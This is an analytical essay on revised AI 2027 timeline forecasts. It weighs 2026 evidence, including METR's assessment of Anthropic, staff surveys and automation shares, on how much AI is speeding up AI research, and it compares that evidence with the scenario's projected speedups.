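By the end of 2025, the authors had accepted a good part of the criticism. Their new AI Futures Model uses one set of equations for the whole path from current AI to superintelligence. The first stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace all of a company's coding staff. This is a lower standard than a superhuman coder, because it drops the old requirement for speed and numbers. The second stage ends when AI research taste matches that of the best human researcher, and the third covers AIs improving themselves without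 human help.

The new model still extrapolates METR's task lengths, but it ties them to effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so slower growth in chips or staff delays the result. It also treats experiment compute as a separate input to research, whereas the old model for the coder's date counted only labour.

With Lifland's median settings, the old task-length model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling got easier, and in September 2028 if it didn't. The new model predicts one in December 2031, about five years after the first date and three years after the second. AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

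| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as an input | 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly for the task-length trend | 1 year |

The largest item came partly from an assumption the authors hadn't realised they were making. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, which would be true only if ideas never got harder to find. The authors had also overestimated how much AIs would help on the way to a superhuman coder, and about half of that error came from a bug. They said these improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had.

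To forecast the speed afterwards, the new model relies less on r and more on how quickly AIs improve at research taste. The authors estimated this rate from how quickly AIs had moved through the range of human performance on other measures. In AI 2027, each doubling of the multiplier took about 70% as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. Five doublings would then take 7.4 times as long as the first, compared with 2.8 times under the old assumption. Growth in compute and better coding offset some of this slowdown.

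The new model's later median date doesn't rule out the June chapter's pace, however, because the simulations vary widely. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of them, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. Among the simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, that 17% rises to 35%, because the settings that bring the coder early also tend to make progress faster afterwards.

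Both authors adjusted the model's results by judgement. Lifland put his median for an automated coder in mid-2032, more than a year later than the model did with his settings, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but still expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in AI 2027, perhaps a year or two slower. He was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's task lengths, and said he would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up engineers' work, if someone had measured it well every six months for the past few years.

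## What has been measured in AI companies since

The kind of figures Kokotajlo had wanted began to appear in 2026, though nearly all come from Anthropic. Coding uplift is the easiest to ask about, but it is the least useful for judging the June forecast, in which OpenBrain's models improve 5.5 times as fast as they would without AI.

### Trials with and without AI

In the first trial, for which METR gathered data between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete their tasks when they used AI tools. Those tools date from around the time AI 2027 was published, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

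METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. This time AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR did not trust the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helps those developers most, so the trial likely understates the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

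Of the evidence here, only the trials directly compare work with and without AI. Such trials get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Neither trial took place inside an AI company, where staff can use models that the public doesn't have.

### What Anthropic's staff report

In April 2026, Anthropic asked its staff how much more productive AI made them. The geometric mean of their answers was 4x. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, this figure taken literally would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

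METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company cited in February as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. That difficulty also applies to the April survey, whatever its sample size.

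A biased survey can still show a trend if the bias stays the same. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) noted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the staff's estimates of coding uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x estimate, was above Anthropic's long-term trend.

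Kokotajlo's own estimates were more cautious. He put coding uplift in August at 2x, expected the gain over 1x to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would need an uplift of 20x. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

By October the staff's estimates were much higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

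### Who writes the code and who leads the work

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that code per engineer had risen 8x by the second quarter of that year, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Even a true 8x gain would speed up research by much less, since experiments would take as long as before.

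The share of the work that AI directs is a better guide to the scenario. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company produced these figures itself, using ratings from its own models.

Anthropic's engineers direct and review code more than they type it, so they already seem to work much as OpenBrain's do in January 2027, as managers of AIs. They are still far from the situation in the June chapter, where most of the human staff can no longer contribute. In August, people still led about three-quarters of the work at Anthropic.

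METR's interviews with the staff support this. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". That could still change quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

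### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of roughly two and a half METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

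Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

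Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR offered two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9x is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

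Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the closest real counterpart to OpenBrain's multiplier, and details of possible bottlenecks. As Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check that either.

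Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. A doubling of the pace due to AI is a threshold in the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

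### Is AI the cause?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts, offered another explanation for the jump. In 2024, companies began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. nostalgebraist pointed out that this acceleration was mostly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain a year later. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough yet.

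This fits METR's view of how the acceleration began. METR and Nostalgebraist disagree about why it has lasted, and METR's evidence on that is mostly redacted. Nostalgebraist's explanation has the advantage that anyone can check it against public scores.

Part of the rise may also come from one unusually strong family of models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports that METR's data fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, plus a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Unreleased models make it harder to explain the whole rise by a single jump. Mowshowitz noted that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

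If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that compute has kept growing at its usual rate, so algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times faster to double the overall pace. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the elasticity between them is 1, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need a 4x to 9x speedup. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so she raised the estimate to about 10x, close to the 12x from the Slack polls.

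That agreement depends on her choice of elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, twelve times the labour would make algorithms improve √12, or about 3.5, times faster. METR's figures imply only about 2.4x for AI's part, if algorithms and compute contribute equally to progress. Cotra can attribute the difference to ideas having become harder to find. But an elasticity of 0.7 would also explain it, since twelve times the labour would then give about 2.5x, and at that elasticity OpenBrain could not reach its 10x. Emoji votes are much too rough to distinguish these explanations.

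METR's figures do count against the most severe bottlenecks. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 2x, below the 2.4x. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reached a similar view without this calculation. He thought the report ruled out the strongest claims about compute but not a bottleneck that appears a little later, which he had always found more plausible. He now expected AI to automate AI research much sooner, but was only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

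### How the figures compare with AI 2027

In February 2026, the scenario's authors judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, counting from April 2025, the events of June 2027 would happen in August 2028. In August 2026 they raised their estimate to 70–90%, which would put the same events between September 2027 and May 2028.

Then METR's report appeared. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times faster. The calculation is roughly this:

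1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The 1.7x covers all progress in capabilities, so it is comparable to June's overall speedup of 5.5x, not the 10x multiplier. The scenario's half-and-half formula can also convert the 1.7x into a multiplier. The table shows the results for several of METR's estimates, with AI's share kept at 80% throughout.

| METR's estimate | AI-driven speedup | Implied multiplier | Nearest point in AI 2027 |
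|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x, lowest analysis | 1.1x | 1.2x | Before Agent-1 |
| 1.4x, all developers | 1.3x | 1.6x | Agent-1, early 2026 |
| 1.9x, main analysis | 1.7x | 2.4x | Shortly before Agent-2, January 2027 |
| 2.9x, highest analysis | 2.5x | 4.0x | Agent-3, March 2027 |

Anthropic could be most of a year behind OpenBrain or several months ahead of it, depending on how METR analyses the same benchmark scores.

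Lifland and colleagues said that 1.7x was five months ahead of the scenario. The half-and-half formula gives a smaller lead. OpenBrain's overall speedup reaches 2x in January 2027, so it must pass 1.7x by then, less than three months after METR finished its work. Lifland and colleagues presumably converted the figures differently.

The formula may give algorithms too little weight. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities, although he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If algorithms supplied three-quarters of progress instead of half, OpenBrain's 10x multiplier would give an overall speedup of 7.75x in June, while Anthropic's overall speedup of 1.7x would imply a multiplier of only 1.9x. The speedup forecast for June would therefore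 be higher, and Anthropic would be further from it.

The AI-driven speedup would have to more than triple in about seven months to match the scenario's 5.5x in June 2027. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that it was 1.2x in May 2026. The gain above 1x would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. At that rate, the speedup would be about 4x in June 2027 and would reach 5.5x in August. This trend is based on only two points, and one of them is a guess multiplied by an uncertain measurement.

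### The authors' new forecasts

The 1.7x speedup surprised the authors. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speedup by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a smaller speedup, of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

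On 10 November all of the update's authors said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AIs better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Their definition of a superhuman AI researcher is now looser than the scenario's. It requires only that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, and it sets no speed or number of copies.

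They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
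| Staff estimates of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

The February date moves later when the model must also match the 1.2x for May, because progress between May and November was slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7x.

The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions, and that staff may overestimate their own speedup. They called their analysis of why the old model had been wrong "highly preliminary".

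The dates agree fairly well, but the five methods are not independent because they all rely on data from Anthropic, either its staff's estimates and automation records or METR's reading of its progress. The authors named METR's report as the biggest reason they changed their minds. If the true AI-driven speedup is closer to the 1.3x that the all-developer estimate implies, it is about what Greenblatt expected before the report, and much of the case for moving the forecast earlier disappears.
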